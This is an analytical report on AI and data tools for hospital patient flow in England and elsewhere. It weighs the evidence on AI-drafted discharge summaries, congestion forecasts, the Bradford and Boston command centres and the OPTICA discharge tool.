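In England, the clinician who signs a summary is accountable for its contents, including any text the AI wrote. NHS England's letter *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026) states that users remain responsible for reviewing and approving AI-generated information before anyone relies on it.

Under the letter, hospital boards should also make sure that staff are trained, everyone knows how to report incidents, and someone monitors the risks. They should consider automation bias and negotiate contracts that let them check performance when a supplier updates its model. These duties apply to voice products whether or not they are legally medical devices. The letter doesn't settle who must compensate an injured patient, which could depend on the facts of the case and the hospital's contract with the supplier.

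The Royal College of Physicians argues that clinicians and hospitals bear more of the responsibility for a tool's errors when the tool falls outside device regulation. This seems right, and it is a particular problem with omissions. A doctor can fairly answer for approving a false statement on the page, but is harder to blame for not noticing that the tool left out one fact from 40 notes, especially if the hospital bought the tool to save the time of reading them all.

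### What monitoring would have to record

Monitoring has to let investigators trace a patient's injury back to the cause of the error. For this, a hospital would need to keep at least five things.

| Record | Question it would help to answer |
|---|---|
| Whether each summary began as an AI draft | Do AI-assisted summaries lead to more incidents than others? |
| The unedited draft and the signed version | Did the model or the clinician make the error? |
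| The notes the model received | Did the model leave out a fact or never receive it? |
| The model version and the prompt | Did errors increase after an update? |
| Errors that GPs, patients and other hospitals find later | What did the clinician's review miss? |

The first record matters because a raw count of incidents can mislead. Suppose doctors at a hospital sign 20,000 AI-assisted summaries and 5,000 written without AI, and the hospital later links eight incidents to the first group and four to the second. The AI-assisted summaries account for twice as many incidents but have half the rate, at 4 per 10,000 compared with 8. The rates could also mislead, because doctors may have used AI for the easier patients.

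Automated scores can help, but they had limits in NHS England's tests of Safe Summarisation. The team added a made-up disease to synthetic patient notes to see whether its monitoring would detect the change. The monitoring missed it, apparently because the summarising model could infer roughly what the disease was from the context, and the model judging the summaries had no information about the disease either. The scores fell only after the team removed the patients' symptoms and other details from the notes. In another test, the team summarised and scored the same notes 500 times, and the completeness scores varied widely, so a single low score may be due to chance.

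When the team replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 4.6 Sonnet, both made by Anthropic, the summaries scored higher for completeness and concision but lower for readability. Clinicians would still have to decide whether that was an improvement for a GP with ten minutes to read the summary.

Tortus's filter for removing hallucinations reduced the share of text sections containing them from 2.9% to 1.3% in real use. But the company acknowledges that detecting such errors still relies largely on users reviewing the text. If a hospital counts only the errors its doctors catch, the tool will appear safer when they check less carefully, so reports from outside the hospital are essential.

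Templeman-Coleman describes change control plans, in which a maker agrees in advance which updates it can make without seeking approval each time. The UK's provisions for these plans cover only devices that an approved body oversees, which leaves out Class I tools. NHS England's team warns that many small changes to a model and its prompts could add up to a product quite different from the one originally tested. A hospital could guard against this by comparing each update with the original version as well as the previous one.

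## Whether congestion forecasts and command centres improve flow

There is no good evidence yet that congestion forecasts get patients into beds sooner. A Boston hospital that gave its bed managers daily forecasts placed slightly fewer patients on the wrong wards. The most thorough study of a command centre, in Bradford, England, found no clear effect on emergency waits, length of stay or safety. But Bradford's system seems to have used little machine learning, so the study mostly tested live displays and a new way of organising staff.

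### How a forecast becomes a warning

A bed manager starts with the beds free now, adds the expected departures and subtracts the expected admissions. Suppose a hospital has 20 free beds at 7 a.m. and expects 70 departures and 85 admissions by midnight. It should end the day with five beds free. But if 45 of the new patients need beds by noon, when only 15 people have left, ten will be boarding. A forecast of the day's totals would not show this shortage, so a useful system repeats the calculation for each part of the day.

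The planned admissions are on the surgical list, and a discharge prediction model can estimate the departures. Emergency admissions are harder to predict. If 60 of the 85 admissions are emergencies and they arrive independently, there will be more than 65 on about one day in four by chance, even if 60 is the correct average. The five spare beds would not be enough on those days. A forecast that gives the probability of running out of beds is therefore more useful than a forecast of "five beds free".

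Some responses to a congestion warning need more notice than others. Staff can move a patient to another ward within an hour or two. Opening extra beds usually means finding nurses for them, so managers may have to call people in a shift ahead. If managers postpone planned surgery, they should decide the day before so that patients don't fast and travel for nothing.

Forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they are made. In a study covered by the 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, Cheng and colleagues predicted the number of patients in one emergency department with a root mean square error of about four patients one hour ahead and eight patients four hours ahead. Managers may therefore have to use the least reliable forecasts when deciding whether to cancel operations, which is their most disruptive decision.

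### Boston's bed placement dashboard

Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston, tried using forecasts to help its bed managers assign patients admitted through the emergency department to wards. Requests for beds build up overnight, but most patients don't leave until later in the day. At 7 a.m. each day, a dashboard showed the managers how many patients were on each ward, how many would probably leave that day, and how many would need intensive care.

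Suppose a surgical patient is waiting in the emergency department and the only free bed is on a medical ward. The manager can use that bed now or wait for a surgical one. If the dashboard predicts that six surgical patients will leave today, waiting makes more sense. The patient then gets nurses and doctors who specialise in their condition, but waits longer in the emergency department.

The researchers tested the dashboard in May and June 2019. The nurse who managed beds reported using it on 15 of 42 working days, and on those days also asked nurses on each floor how many patients they expected to leave. The model's forecast of total discharges was typically wrong by 11.5%, and the nurses' combined estimate by 16%. The model also spared the bed manager from asking every floor, which there was rarely time to do.

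The error had been only about 6% in tests on past data. The researchers blame the model's age and recommend retraining it twice a year. The hospital had also installed single decision trees, which staff could follow, instead of more accurate methods that combine many trees.

To measure the effect on patients, the researchers compared the change between April and July 2019, before and after the dashboard arrived, with the change between the same months of 2018. They estimated that the dashboard reduced placements on the wrong specialty's ward by 4%. The result was statistically significant, but it holds only if nothing else changed in the spring or summer of 2019.

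Wrong placements could also fall because patients wait longer for the right bed, so boarding times matter. The researchers compared 2,117 admissions on days with and without reported use of the dashboard, matching them by weekday and hour. They report that both boarding time and placement improved in most cases, but this was based on a median effect of zero or better, which could mean that little changed. The nurse may also have used the dashboard on some days without reporting it, which would hide part of any benefit. The results are encouraging for placement but don't show whether patients got beds sooner.

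### The Bradford evaluation

Bradford Royal Infirmary, which has about 800 beds, opened its command centre in November 2019. The centre seats up to 30 staff in front of a wall of eight large screens. Displays called "tiles" show free beds, the state of the emergency department, transfers, discharge tasks and patients who are getting worse. A senior nurse might check at 8 a.m. which patients are due to leave, visit their wards from about 9 to ask what is delaying them, and return at 11:30 to compile a midday report.

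*Implementing an artificial intelligence command centre in the NHS* (Johnson, McCrorie and colleagues, 2024) combined hospital records from January 2018 to August 2021 with 72 hours of observation and interviews with 15 staff. It also used interviews with four staff at a comparison hospital in Huddersfield, 15 miles away, and records from the trust that runs it.

The researchers divided the period into five phases. The first six months were the baseline. A general programme to improve patient flow began in July 2018, the tiles came into use from May 2019, and the centre went live in December 2019. Hospital-wide training, which the pandemic had interrupted, resumed in May 2021. The researchers used an interrupted time series to compare each later phase with the baseline.

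| Phase | Deaths, Bradford | Deaths, comparison trust | Readmissions, Bradford | Readmissions, comparison trust | Length of stay, Bradford |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow programme, July 2018 | −1.4 | −2.0 | −2.7 | No significant rise | −8.8 hours |
| Tiles introduced, May 2019 | −1.5 | −2.3 | −2.5 | +2.6 | −8.9 hours |
| Centre live, December 2019 | −1.3 | −1.3 | −2.0 | +3.6 | −1.7 hours |
| Training resumed, May 2021 | −2.5 | −3.1 | −0.7 | +2.2 | −0.5 hours |

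The figures for deaths and for readmissions within 72 hours are estimated changes from the baseline, in percentage points of emergency admissions. None of the changes in length of stay was statistically significant, and neither was Bradford's last change in readmissions.

Mortality fell in Bradford, but it fell by at least as much at the comparison trust, so the command centre probably wasn't the reason. The estimated fall of 2.5 percentage points is also hard to believe, because only 1.5% of Bradford's emergency patients died in the baseline period. The estimate is relative to the mortality a statistical model projected without the changes. Actual mortality in the last phase was 1.1%, which implies a projection of about 3.6%. Six months of baseline data, running from winter into summer, is a weak basis for projecting three years ahead.

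Bradford did better than the comparison trust on readmissions, but the timing doesn't suggest that the command centre was the reason. Bradford's average readmission rate fell from 8.2% to 6.8% during the flow programme, before staff had any command centre tiles, and then barely changed. The comparison trust's rate nearly doubled in 2019, from under 3%, which makes Bradford look better by contrast. That increase may reflect a change in how the comparison trust admitted or recorded patients.

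*Effect of a hospital command centre on patient safety* reports that the rate of sepsis after surgery in Bradford did not change significantly, but it has no sepsis figures from the comparison trust. An analysis that counted only the technology as the change, and treated the flow programme as separate, found no significant effect on any of the three safety measures.

*The impact of hospital command centre on patient flow and data quality* (Mebrahtu, McInerney and colleagues, 2023) reports changes in emergency department waits after a command centre went live, without a comparison site. Patients waited 9.7 minutes less between arrival and assessment, but the time from treatment to the end of the visit rose by 53.4 minutes. Both figures are differences between the average for that phase and the baseline average, with no adjustment for the pandemic. Patients could easily have been assessed faster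 because fewer people came to the department during lockdowns, and infection control could have delayed their departure.

The time from arrival to treatment did not change significantly until the last phase, when an adjusted analysis put the increase at 62 minutes.

Emergency patients stayed 77 hours on average in the baseline period and 97 hours after the centre went live. Most of that increase disappears once the analysis allows for the pandemic. Going live was estimated to shorten stays by 1.7 hours, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a ten-hour reduction to a seven-hour increase. The study was therefore too imprecise to detect a reduction of three hours, which would be useful.

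The hospital had hoped that using the data would improve its quality, but the share of emergency visits with no recorded treatment time rose from 34% in the baseline period to 54% after the centre went live, then fell to 15% in the last phase. These changes also make the figures on waits less reliable. An average wait for treatment can include only patients with a recorded treatment time, who made up 46% of visits after the centre went live and 85% in the last phase. Some of the 62-minute increase in waits may therefore come from counting different patients.

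The pandemic began to affect the hospital about three months after the centre went live, which left very little normal operation to study. The comparison hospital also stopped being a proper comparison, because its managers visited Bradford during the study and started a similar centre. Johnson and colleagues therefore conclude that they couldn't isolate the centre's effect. The centre may have had an effect, but the study gives hospitals no reason to expect shorter stays.

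### What the staff did with the screens

Staff views of the Bradford command centre were more positive than its measured results. Staff said the centre had helped them through the pandemic and given people somewhere to take problems that involved several departments. One manager saw some benefit in simply putting the people who managed patient flow in the same room. A hospital could do that without buying software, so a fair test of the technology would compare a command centre with a shared office that has ordinary computers and telephones.

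The screens did help with particular decisions. When ward staff said their patients were too sick for them to take another, command centre staff could look up how many had worrying vital signs. If only one did, they might send a healthcare assistant instead of a registered nurse, to help with washing and feeding. Another tile flagged any patient who still hadn't moved 30 minutes after being assigned a clean, empty bed.

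But staff often didn't trust the data enough to act on it. Johnson and colleagues watched them telephone wards for up-to-date figures and write bed numbers on paper forms. At one meeting, a senior clinician pointed out that 24 patients were past their expected discharge dates and 62 had no date, so the display of hospital capacity could not be right.

Incentives were part of the problem. Interviewees suggested that wards might delay recording a free bed because the command centre would quickly send them another patient. A nurse who waits an hour to update the record gets an hour to catch up, while a patient waits an hour longer in A&E. A better forecasting model would not fix this, and might make it worse if nurses learned that prompt updates brought more work. Managers could reduce the temptation to delay by agreeing with each ward how soon after a discharge it must take the next patient.

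### Mostly live display

Bradford's command centre was known for AI from the start. Bradford Teaching Hospitals' *The future of healthcare* calls it Europe's first AI-powered hospital command centre. GE HealthCare's *Bradford Teaching Hospitals Set to Transform Care with Command Centre* (2019), a press release from the supplier, says the centre uses machine learning. The research protocol, *Evaluating the safety and patient impacts of an artificial intelligence command centre*, also mentions predictive models.

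The final evaluation describes simpler technology. Software collected data from the hospital's systems, "rule-based algorithms" interpreted it and raised alerts, and screens displayed the results. The 30-minute alert for stalled transfers was one such rule. The tile for deteriorating patients used NEWS2, a standard score that nurses calculate from vital signs. The capacity tile did estimate future capacity, but it used expected discharge dates that ward staff were supposed to keep up to date.

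According to the published description, staff mostly used live displays and fixed rules, though the system may have included some machine learning that the evaluation doesn't describe. The disappointing results are therefore weak evidence about whether a good machine-learning forecast would help.

*Implementation of the Registered Nurses’ Association of Ontario Best Practice Guidelines* describes a "predictive engine" at Humber River in Toronto that uses machine learning to analyse up to 120,000 data points a minute. The paper's example is an alert for patients who have tested positive for delirium but for whom no doctor has ordered the right care plan within four hours. The alert could be valuable, but checking for a missing order doesn't require a prediction, so it is hard to tell from outside whether machine learning produces it. Before crediting or blaming AI for a result, a hospital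 should ask the supplier which outputs come from a trained model and how accurate each one is.

### The gains that hospitals report

Hospitals' own figures look much better than Bradford's. Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore has reported that, with its command centre, emergency patients got a bed 3.5 hours sooner, ambulances set off 43 minutes sooner, and transfers from other hospitals "improved by 46%", which could mean more transfers or faster ones. *Effect of a hospital command centre on patient safety*, which repeats these figures, describes such reports as preliminary and not based on systematic studies.

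The gains may be real, since a hospital where bed managers work in separate offices and each department guards its own beds could well save hours by bringing the managers together. But a hospital usually opens a command centre as part of a larger effort, with new managers, new rules and sometimes new beds, so a before-and-after figure reflects the combined effect of all these changes. Hospitals with disappointing results also have less reason to publicise them.

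Predicted benefits deserve the same caution. Before the Bradford centre opened, Healthcare IT News' *Bradford Teaching Hospitals to launch AI-powered, NASA-inspired command centre* reported that the hospital, which regularly used more than 96% of its beds, expected shorter stays and less need for extra wards. The later study did not detect shorter stays. At that occupancy, a coordinator also has few free beds to allocate. If 770 of 800 beds are full and 40 people need one, better information can help staff decide who gets the 30 free beds, but ten patients still have to wait until someone leaves.

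### Thirty-two studies, one live test

A 2026 review of 32 studies on AI and data science for crowding and patient flow in emergency departments shows that researchers have rarely tested forecasts in use. Of those studies, 24 each covered a single department.

| Stage of evidence | Studies out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Tested on a later period than the training data | 9 |
| Tested at another site | 4 |
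| Tested prospectively, with live data | 1 |
| Built into staff's routine work | 1 |
| Showed a measured improvement in real operations | 0 |

Arnaud and colleagues used triage information to predict whether emergency patients would be admitted and how many beds the hospital would need. The model ran live during the COVID-19 pandemic, and staff saw its predictions on a dashboard. It was right about 86% of the time, but the study did not show that patients moved through the hospital any faster.

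The zero is weaker evidence against these tools because many of the 32 studies weren't trying to change anything. One used invented patients, and another examined how an expansion of public health insurance affected emergency waits. Most of the rest predicted how long individual patients would wait or stay, and only a minority forecast crowding. The 32 studies don't include the Boston dashboard, for which a measured improvement was reported.

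The review may also have missed relevant work. It searched for studies published before 2025 and used two language models to screen titles and abstracts. In a test on 150 papers, the better model found 64 of the 80 relevant ones. People checked the cases where the models disagreed or had low confidence, but a paper that both models rejected with high confidence would have been excluded without a human check.

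Some of the accuracy figures are very high. Giunta and colleagues' model predicted whether an emergency department would be overcrowded the next day with an AUROC of 0.997, and about 96% of its warnings were correct. Its inputs included the previous day's crowding. If crowded days tend to follow crowded days, much of this accuracy may come from predicting that tomorrow will be like today, which staff could do without a model. Warnings of a surge after a quiet spell are more valuable, and a hospital should check a model's accuracy on those days separately.

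### False alarms and missed surges

Serious shortages are fairly rare in many hospitals, so even a good model will raise many false alarms. Suppose a hospital has a serious shortage on 10 days in 100, and a model warns of 8 of them but also gives warnings on 9 of the other 90 days. It catches 80% of the shortages, but more than half of its 17 warnings are false alarms.

Whether false alarms are acceptable depends on how staff respond to them. If they call in two nurses who turn out not to be needed, the hospital pays for shifts it didn't need and the nurses lose a day off. If they postpone ten operations, ten patients stay in pain for longer, some may get worse, and surgeons and beds go unused. If the forecast misses a surge, patients board in corridors and ambulances queue outside, with no time left to bring in help.

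A calculation can set the probability threshold for each action. Acting is worthwhile when the probability of a shortage is greater than C ÷ (L × e), where C is the cost of acting, L is the harm a shortage would do if nobody acted, and e is the share of that harm the action would prevent. Suppose a shortage would do harm valued at £40,000, and calling in extra nurses would cost £2,000 and prevent a quarter of that harm. Calling them in would be worthwhile when the probability is above 20%. If postponing operations would cost £24,000 and prevent three-quarters of the harm, the threshold would be 80%.

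These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the harm of a night in a corridor exactly. But the calculation shows why a single red light for "congestion expected" is a poor design. A manager needs a well-calibrated probability and a different threshold for each action. The hospital also needs to know how well its actions work. If extra nurses prevented only a tenth of the harm, the threshold for calling them in would rise from 20% to 50%.

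### Why a useful warning can look wrong

The better staff respond to a forecast bed shortage, the less accurate the forecast appears. Suppose a model correctly predicts on Monday that the hospital will be ten beds short on Tuesday. Managers open six beds and get four patients home early, so on Tuesday no admitted patient is left waiting in the emergency department for a bed. A comparison of the forecast with what happened will count it as a false alarm, and a hospital that judges the model on accuracy alone might stop using it even though it works.

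Retraining can make this worse. When staff open beds after a warning and prevent a shortage, the new training data records a day without a shortage but not what staff did to prevent it. The updated model may then stop warning about such days. Staff would stop opening beds, the shortages would return, and the model would learn to warn again.

Hospitals can avoid part of the problem by forecasting things that their response doesn't change. Opening a ward has little effect on how many people fall ill, so a hospital can still check its forecast of emergency arrivals against the actual number. Forecasts of departures are harder to check because hospitals often use them to speed departures up. To check them, staff would need to record every action they took and when, so that analysts could estimate how many beds would have been free without those actions.

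A record of actions still can't show what would have happened on the same day without the warning. To find out, a hospital could have software choose at random whether to show the warning on days when the predicted risk is close to the threshold and it is unclear whether acting is worthwhile. Managers would still see all the high-risk warnings. After a few months, the hospital could compare boarding times, cancelled operations and staffing costs between days with and without the warning. The Boston hospital came close to this design by accident, when maintenance work largely determined which days its dashboard was in use.

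## Whether local gains reach the rest of the health system

A shorter stay on one ward helps other patients only if it frees a bed that somebody needs, and if pharmacies, transport and social care can keep up with the departures. The most extensive figures come from English hospitals that use OPTICA, the shared list of patients waiting to leave. Delay days fell at those hospitals on average, but NHS England says it can't tell whether OPTICA caused the fall. Its published OPTICA figures also don't cover waits in A&E.

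### How a shorter stay frees beds

Little's law, which the American operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, links the number of patients in a hospital to how often they arrive and how long they stay:

occupied beds = arrivals per day × average stay in days

Suppose a hospital admits 95 patients a day and they stay five days on average. It then has 475 beds full on average (95 × 5). If the average stay falls by six hours, or 5%, which is about what Hartford reports, the hospital has about 451 beds full, which frees 24.

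The hospital can keep those 24 beds free or fill them. If patients are waiting, the same 475 beds can now serve 100 arrivals a day instead of 95. The wards will then look as full as before, so anyone who judged the change by occupancy alone would miss the five extra patients treated each day.

The law deals in averages, so it doesn't show whether beds come free early enough in the day for the patients who need them.

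### Why waits rise steeply in a nearly full hospital

Patients arrive unevenly, so a hospital needs spare beds for busy days. A standard queueing model called Erlang C estimates how many patients will have to wait and for how long. These are its results for a 500-bed hospital with an average stay of five days.

| Arrivals per day | Beds in use on average | Patients who wait for a bed | Average wait for those who do |
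|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 450 (90%) | 1% | 2.4 hours |
| 95 | 475 (95%) | 18% | 4.8 hours |
| 98 | 490 (98%) | 55% | 12 hours |
| 99 | 495 (99%) | 75% | 24 hours |

Arrivals rise by 10% from the top row to the bottom, and the average wait rises tenfold. In this model, the average wait among patients who have to wait is the average stay divided by the number of spare beds. With an average stay of five days, that is 0.2 days when there are 25 spare beds and one day when there are five.

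If the average stay falls to 4.75 days and arrivals remain at 95 a day, the share of patients who wait falls from 18% to about 1%. But if the hospital admits 100 patients a day instead, occupancy returns to 95%, 18% of patients wait again, and their average wait is only about 15 minutes shorter than with the longer stay. How much a shorter stay reduces waiting therefore depends on how many more patients the hospital admits.

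Real hospitals won't match these numbers, because the model assumes that any bed suits any patient and ignores that staff often discharge people faster when wards fill up. Splitting beds between separate wards increases waiting. In a 20-bed ward with an average of 19 beds in use, occupancy is still 95%, but three in four patients would wait, for an average of five days. In practice, a bed manager puts many of them on the wrong ward instead.

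English hospitals averaged 92% occupancy in 2025-26. The Health Foundation put occupancy of adult general and acute beds above 95% in the last four months of 2022. At that level, small time savings could matter a great deal to the next patient in A&E, provided they reduce how long patients occupy beds.

### Saving time on the wrong step

A patient can leave only when the last task is finished. Suppose the woman with pneumonia will have her discharge summary at 11am, her tablets at 1pm and her transport at 3pm. Finishing the summary an hour sooner doesn't get her home any earlier, because she still has to wait for transport. Earlier transport would get her home sooner, but by two hours at most, because the pharmacy then becomes the bottleneck. AI drafts may save a few minutes on each summary, but that gets a patient home sooner only if the summary is the last task to finish.

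Bottlenecks also form where many wards share a service. Say a pharmacy can prepare ten discharge prescriptions an hour, and doctors send it ten at 10am, ten at 11am and ten at noon. It finishes the last batch at 1pm. If better software lets the doctors send all 30 at 10am, the pharmacy still finishes the last ones at 1pm. The doctors save time, but the prescriptions wait longer at the pharmacy, and no patient leaves or frees a bed any earlier.

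A prediction or a shared task list could prompt staff to request social care sooner, but that helps only if local care agencies have capacity. If 12 patients a day need a new carer and the agencies can take on only ten, the queue grows by two a day and reaches 60 after a month, however early the hospital asks.

Nobody knows exactly how much of the delay is due to social care. In February 2020, before NHS England stopped recording responsibility this way, social care was solely or jointly responsible for 40% of delays, according to the Health Foundation. *Using CLD data to assess the causes of discharge delays* (2025), a conference presentation, linked hospital stays to a new collection of councils' social care records. It found that 36% of bed days lost to delayed discharge involved patients for whom the hospital had requested social care. Some of those patients were probably also waiting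 for something else, and the council records still have quality problems. Both figures are still well above the 12% that the King's Fund could attribute to social care with certainty.

Patients can also be delayed at the next stage. The Nuffield Trust counts an average of 2,380 patients a day in August 2026 who were ready to leave community trusts, which run many of England's rehabilitation beds, but had not left. That is roughly a quarter of the patients in those trusts' beds. A hospital that gets better at requesting rehabilitation may still have to wait for a bed because it is occupied by a patient who is ready to go home.

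### Testing the whole chain in a simulation

Researchers can study moving bottlenecks with a discrete event simulation, a computer model that jumps from one event to the next, instead of experimenting on patients. Each simulated patient arrives, takes a bed if one is free, is assigned tasks and leaves when the last one is done. Researchers run the model for thousands of simulated days, change one thing, such as how fast the pharmacy works, and run it again.

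*Combined Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Simulation for Healthcare Process Optimization* (Álvarez-Vázquez, Casal-Guisande and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that combine simulation with AI. Machine learning can make the simulated patients more realistic, for example by predicting how long each one will stay. The simulation can also produce artificial data for training other models. A more ambitious version, called a digital twin, updates itself from a hospital's live data so that managers can test a decision before making it.

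Among 2,506 records, the reviewers found only 22 suitable studies, most of them published since 2021. They conclude that the combination could reduce waiting times, particularly in emergency departments, but in their list of highlights they claim that it does. They did not pool the studies' results, so they give no estimate of how large the reduction might be.

A simulation's reliability depends on its assumptions about what lies outside it. If the model lets every patient leave as soon as the paperwork is ready, faster paperwork will always free beds. If it includes a care agency that takes ten new clients a day, the same improvement may free none. A useful simulation of a discharge tool would therefore include the services patients go to and vary their capacity. Managers could use it to decide which improvement to pay for first, though they would still need to check afterwards whether waits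 fell.

### OPTICA's early results

The results from OPTICA are evidence about coordination more than about AI. North Tees and Hartlepool, a trust in north-east England, built it to replace spreadsheets, which staff emailed to one another and to social care providers and which quickly went out of date. According to NHS England's *New data-led solution reduces delays to patient discharges*, the trust then had 36% fewer stays of 21 days or more, although admissions rose by 7.7%. Clinical staff also spent 9.5 fewer hours a week on unnecessary administration.

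This is impressive, but it comes from the hospital most committed to making the tool work. The average results are much smaller in NHS England's *NHS Federated Data Platform uptake and benefits* (2026), which covers 25 trusts up to the end of March 2026.

| Patients | Average change in delay days |
|---|---|
| In hospital for more than 7 days | −13.58% |
| In hospital for more than 14 days | −13.82% |
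| In hospital for 21 days or more | −15.25% |

The 36% and 15% figures measure different things. If a patient leaves on day 20 instead of day 22, the hospital has one fewer long stay and two fewer delay days. If another patient leaves on day 40 instead of day 60, it has 20 fewer delay days but the same number of long stays. A trust could therefore cut its long stays by a third mainly by discharging patients closest to the 21-day threshold slightly sooner.

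The reported figures also differ between accounts. UKAuthority's *NHS England reports early benefits from data systems* describes a talk that Ayub Bhayat, NHS England's chief data officer, gave when 12 trusts used OPTICA. It gives the 36% as a reduction in average delay days and reports a 25% reduction in long-stay patients. The two 36% figures may be separate results, or somebody may have mixed up the measures. Bhayat's figures led to a forecast that OPTICA could save 1.8 million delay days nationally, worth £700 million. That is about £390 per delay day, which a hospital saves only if it closes the bed.

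Delayed patients occupied about 13,600 beds in English hospitals in April 2026. A 13.6% fall in that number would free about 1,850 beds, or 1.8% of the country's general and acute beds. According to queueing theory, that could shorten waits noticeably in the fullest hospitals. But this estimate assumes that every trust would get the average result, that patients with shorter stays would benefit as much, and that OPTICA caused the observed fall.

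### How NHS England calculates the fall

NHS England's *Methods for the published uptake and benefits information* compares each trust's average weekly figure for delay days in the 12 months before adoption with its average over the latest 12 months. "Adoption" means three months after the software goes live. The method does not include a comparison with trusts that lack OPTICA.

The second period is the latest 12 months rather than the first 12 after adoption, so the gap between the two periods varies a lot. A longer gap brings more unrelated changes into the comparison. North Tees and Hartlepool adopted OPTICA in April 2022. For figures up to March 2026, its baseline would be the second year of the pandemic, and its "after" period would start three years after adoption. A trust that adopted OPTICA in November 2025 would have under five months of data, mostly from winter, to compare with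 a full year.

The three-month rule also means that staff were already using the software during the last three months of each baseline. If OPTICA worked immediately, this would understate its benefit. If the launch disrupted the wards for a few weeks, the baseline would look unusually bad and the later improvement would look too large.

A trust may also look for a discharge tool after an exceptionally bad year, and its delays would then tend to fall back towards normal whether or not it bought one. It is also unclear how NHS England combines the trusts' results into one percentage. If a large trust stays at 1,000 delay days a week and a small one drops from 100 to 70, the average of their two percentage changes is a 15% fall. Their total delay days fall by less than 3%, and only this figure measures the beds freed.

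NHS England added its warning that it cannot "draw conclusions about cause and effect" to this page on 6 June 2026, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *NHS England Federated Data Platform (FDP)* (2026). NHS England also told the regulator that trusts write the success stories on its website and that it does not verify them.

### Some trusts hardly use it

NHS England's reply to a freedom-of-information request, *Request under the Freedom of Information Act 2000* (2026), lists when 28 trusts adopted OPTICA and how many patients each had discharged with its support by December 2025, though NHS England does not hold the patient figure for two of them. These six trusts show the range.

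| Trust | Adopted | Discharges with OPTICA |
|---|---|---|
| Liverpool | August 2023 | 49,048 |
| North Tees and Hartlepool | April 2022 | 39,681 |
| Mid Yorkshire | February 2025 | 13,688 |
| South Tyneside and Sunderland | December 2023 | 6,534 |
| Newcastle | June 2024 | 539 |
| James Paget | November 2024 | 180 |

Four trusts account for nearly half of the 297,943 discharges. Differences in size and start date explain some of this, but not the gap between more than 1,500 patients a month in Liverpool and perhaps a dozen at James Paget. The count is also generous, because it includes every patient for whom staff recorded at least one task in OPTICA before discharge.

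OPTICA is very unlikely to explain any fall in delays at James Paget, and we could learn little from a lack of improvement there about whether the tool works in hospitals that use it properly. An average across trusts that used it properly and trusts that didn't is therefore hard to interpret, whether or not it shows a fall in delays. A better test would be whether delays fell most where staff used the tool most.

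The reply doesn't answer that question. NHS England withheld each trust's change in delay days, saying that the national data are already public, and told the requester how to combine them with the adoption dates. It has since promised the regulator a schedule for publishing results trust by trust. In March 2026 its website counted 25 trusts "realising benefits", three fewer than had adopted the tool by December, and the reason for the difference is unclear. If the average leaves out any trusts that tried OPTICA and saw no benefit, it will overstate the tool's benefit.

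The South Tyneside and Sunderland trust reported a 37% fall in delay days, which the Health Foundation disputes. NHS England's *Digital technology supporting faster discharge in the North East* bases this figure on data from February 2023 to February 2024. The trust adopted OPTICA in late December 2023, so the comparison can include only about two months after adoption. One good winter could produce a fall like that. Delays might also have dropped at first and then risen, in which case the trust and the Health Foundation could both have counted correctly.

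Other products on the platform have equally uneven results. Digital Health's *FT analysis suggests FDP benefits are very uneven* reports a *Financial Times* finding that a small number of hospitals account for much of the reduction in waiting lists. NHS England's reply supports this. Chelsea and Westminster made 84% of the requests to remove patients from outpatient waiting lists. Of 41 trusts using a tool for scheduling operations, 13 treated fewer patients than their earlier activity would predict. *Palantir NHS data platform unused at 29 trusts listed as benefiting* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a later *Guardian* finding that 29 trusts on NHS England's list of beneficiaries say they don't use the platform. These findings don't cover OPTICA, but they are a reason to be wary of any national average from the same programme.

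### What happened when others checked

The main independent check is the Health Foundation's comparison, which found no meaningful difference between trusts with and without OPTICA. NHS England usually answers that the comparison included patients with short stays. Including them can't easily explain the whole disagreement, because long-stay patients probably account for most delay days. Someone who has waited ten days to leave must have been in hospital for at least that long. If long-stay patients accounted for 80% of delay days and their delay days fell by 14%, the total would fall by about 11% unless delays among the other patients got much worse.

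The UK Statistics Authority's *FOI reference* (2026) also records that the Health Foundation calculated the occupancy of bed days, while NHS England counted the delay days that occurred. It is hard to know how much this difference matters without comparing both sets of calculations.

NHS England has also compared trusts that have the tool with trusts that lack it, but has not published the comparison. *NHS data counters claims that £330m Palantir deal has led to 'no improvement'* (Koopman, 2026) describes an internal report from late 2025. According to the report, delay days among long-stay patients fell by 14.1% to 14.9% at trusts with OPTICA and rose by 2.9% to 3.5% at the others. The calculated fall was 28% for patients whom staff managed directly through OPTICA.

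If the two groups of trusts would have followed the same path without OPTICA, these figures would suggest a large benefit of 17 or 18 percentage points. But trusts adopted OPTICA at different times from 2022 to 2025, so analysts have to choose a date to divide "before" from "after" for trusts that never adopted it, and the result may depend on their choice. The 28% figure is weaker evidence still, because staff may decide which patients to manage through the tool, and those patients may be the easiest to help.

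The underlying data are poor as well. *Data Showing Palantir's Positive Impact on NHS Riddled With Errors* (Carroll, 2026) summarises another *Financial Times* analysis, which found irregularities in the discharge figures of 42% of hospital trusts over four years, including falls from hundreds of thousands of delay days to zero. Four trusts admitted that their data contained numerous errors. If NHS England takes a simple average of 25 trusts' percentages, one false drop to zero could raise the reported improvement by up to four percentage points. But the Health Foundation used the same public data, and random errors could just as easily hide a real benefit, so the irregularities weaken both its result and NHS England's.

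The argument has become heated partly because the American company Palantir leads the consortium behind the platform. Powell's *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (2026) reports that two parliamentary committees want the government not to extend Palantir's contract. According to Novara Media's *Hospitals See 'No Notable Improvement' After Using Palantir Tool* (2026), Palantir said that the Health Foundation appears to misunderstand what OPTICA does. In the same article, Steve Black, a former NHS data scientist, argues that the test should be whether hospitals manage all discharges better and free more beds.

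Black has the better case on patient flow, because a patient waiting in A&E needs a bed however long its last occupant stayed. NHS England can still reasonably judge OPTICA on the long-stay patients it was built for if it wants to know whether the tool does its job.

### Effects on other services

Delay days measure a saving inside the hospital. Whether other services benefit depends on changes in boarding, ambulance handovers, readmissions, and the workload of GPs, care homes and neighbouring hospitals. NHS England's OPTICA figures cover delay days and the number of patients discharged, but a few studies of other tools measured some of these effects. The Boston team compared boarding times, the Bradford team looked at emergency waits and readmissions, and the Adelaide team counted readmissions within seven days. Each study dealt mainly with one hospital, and none gives clear evidence of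 a wider benefit.

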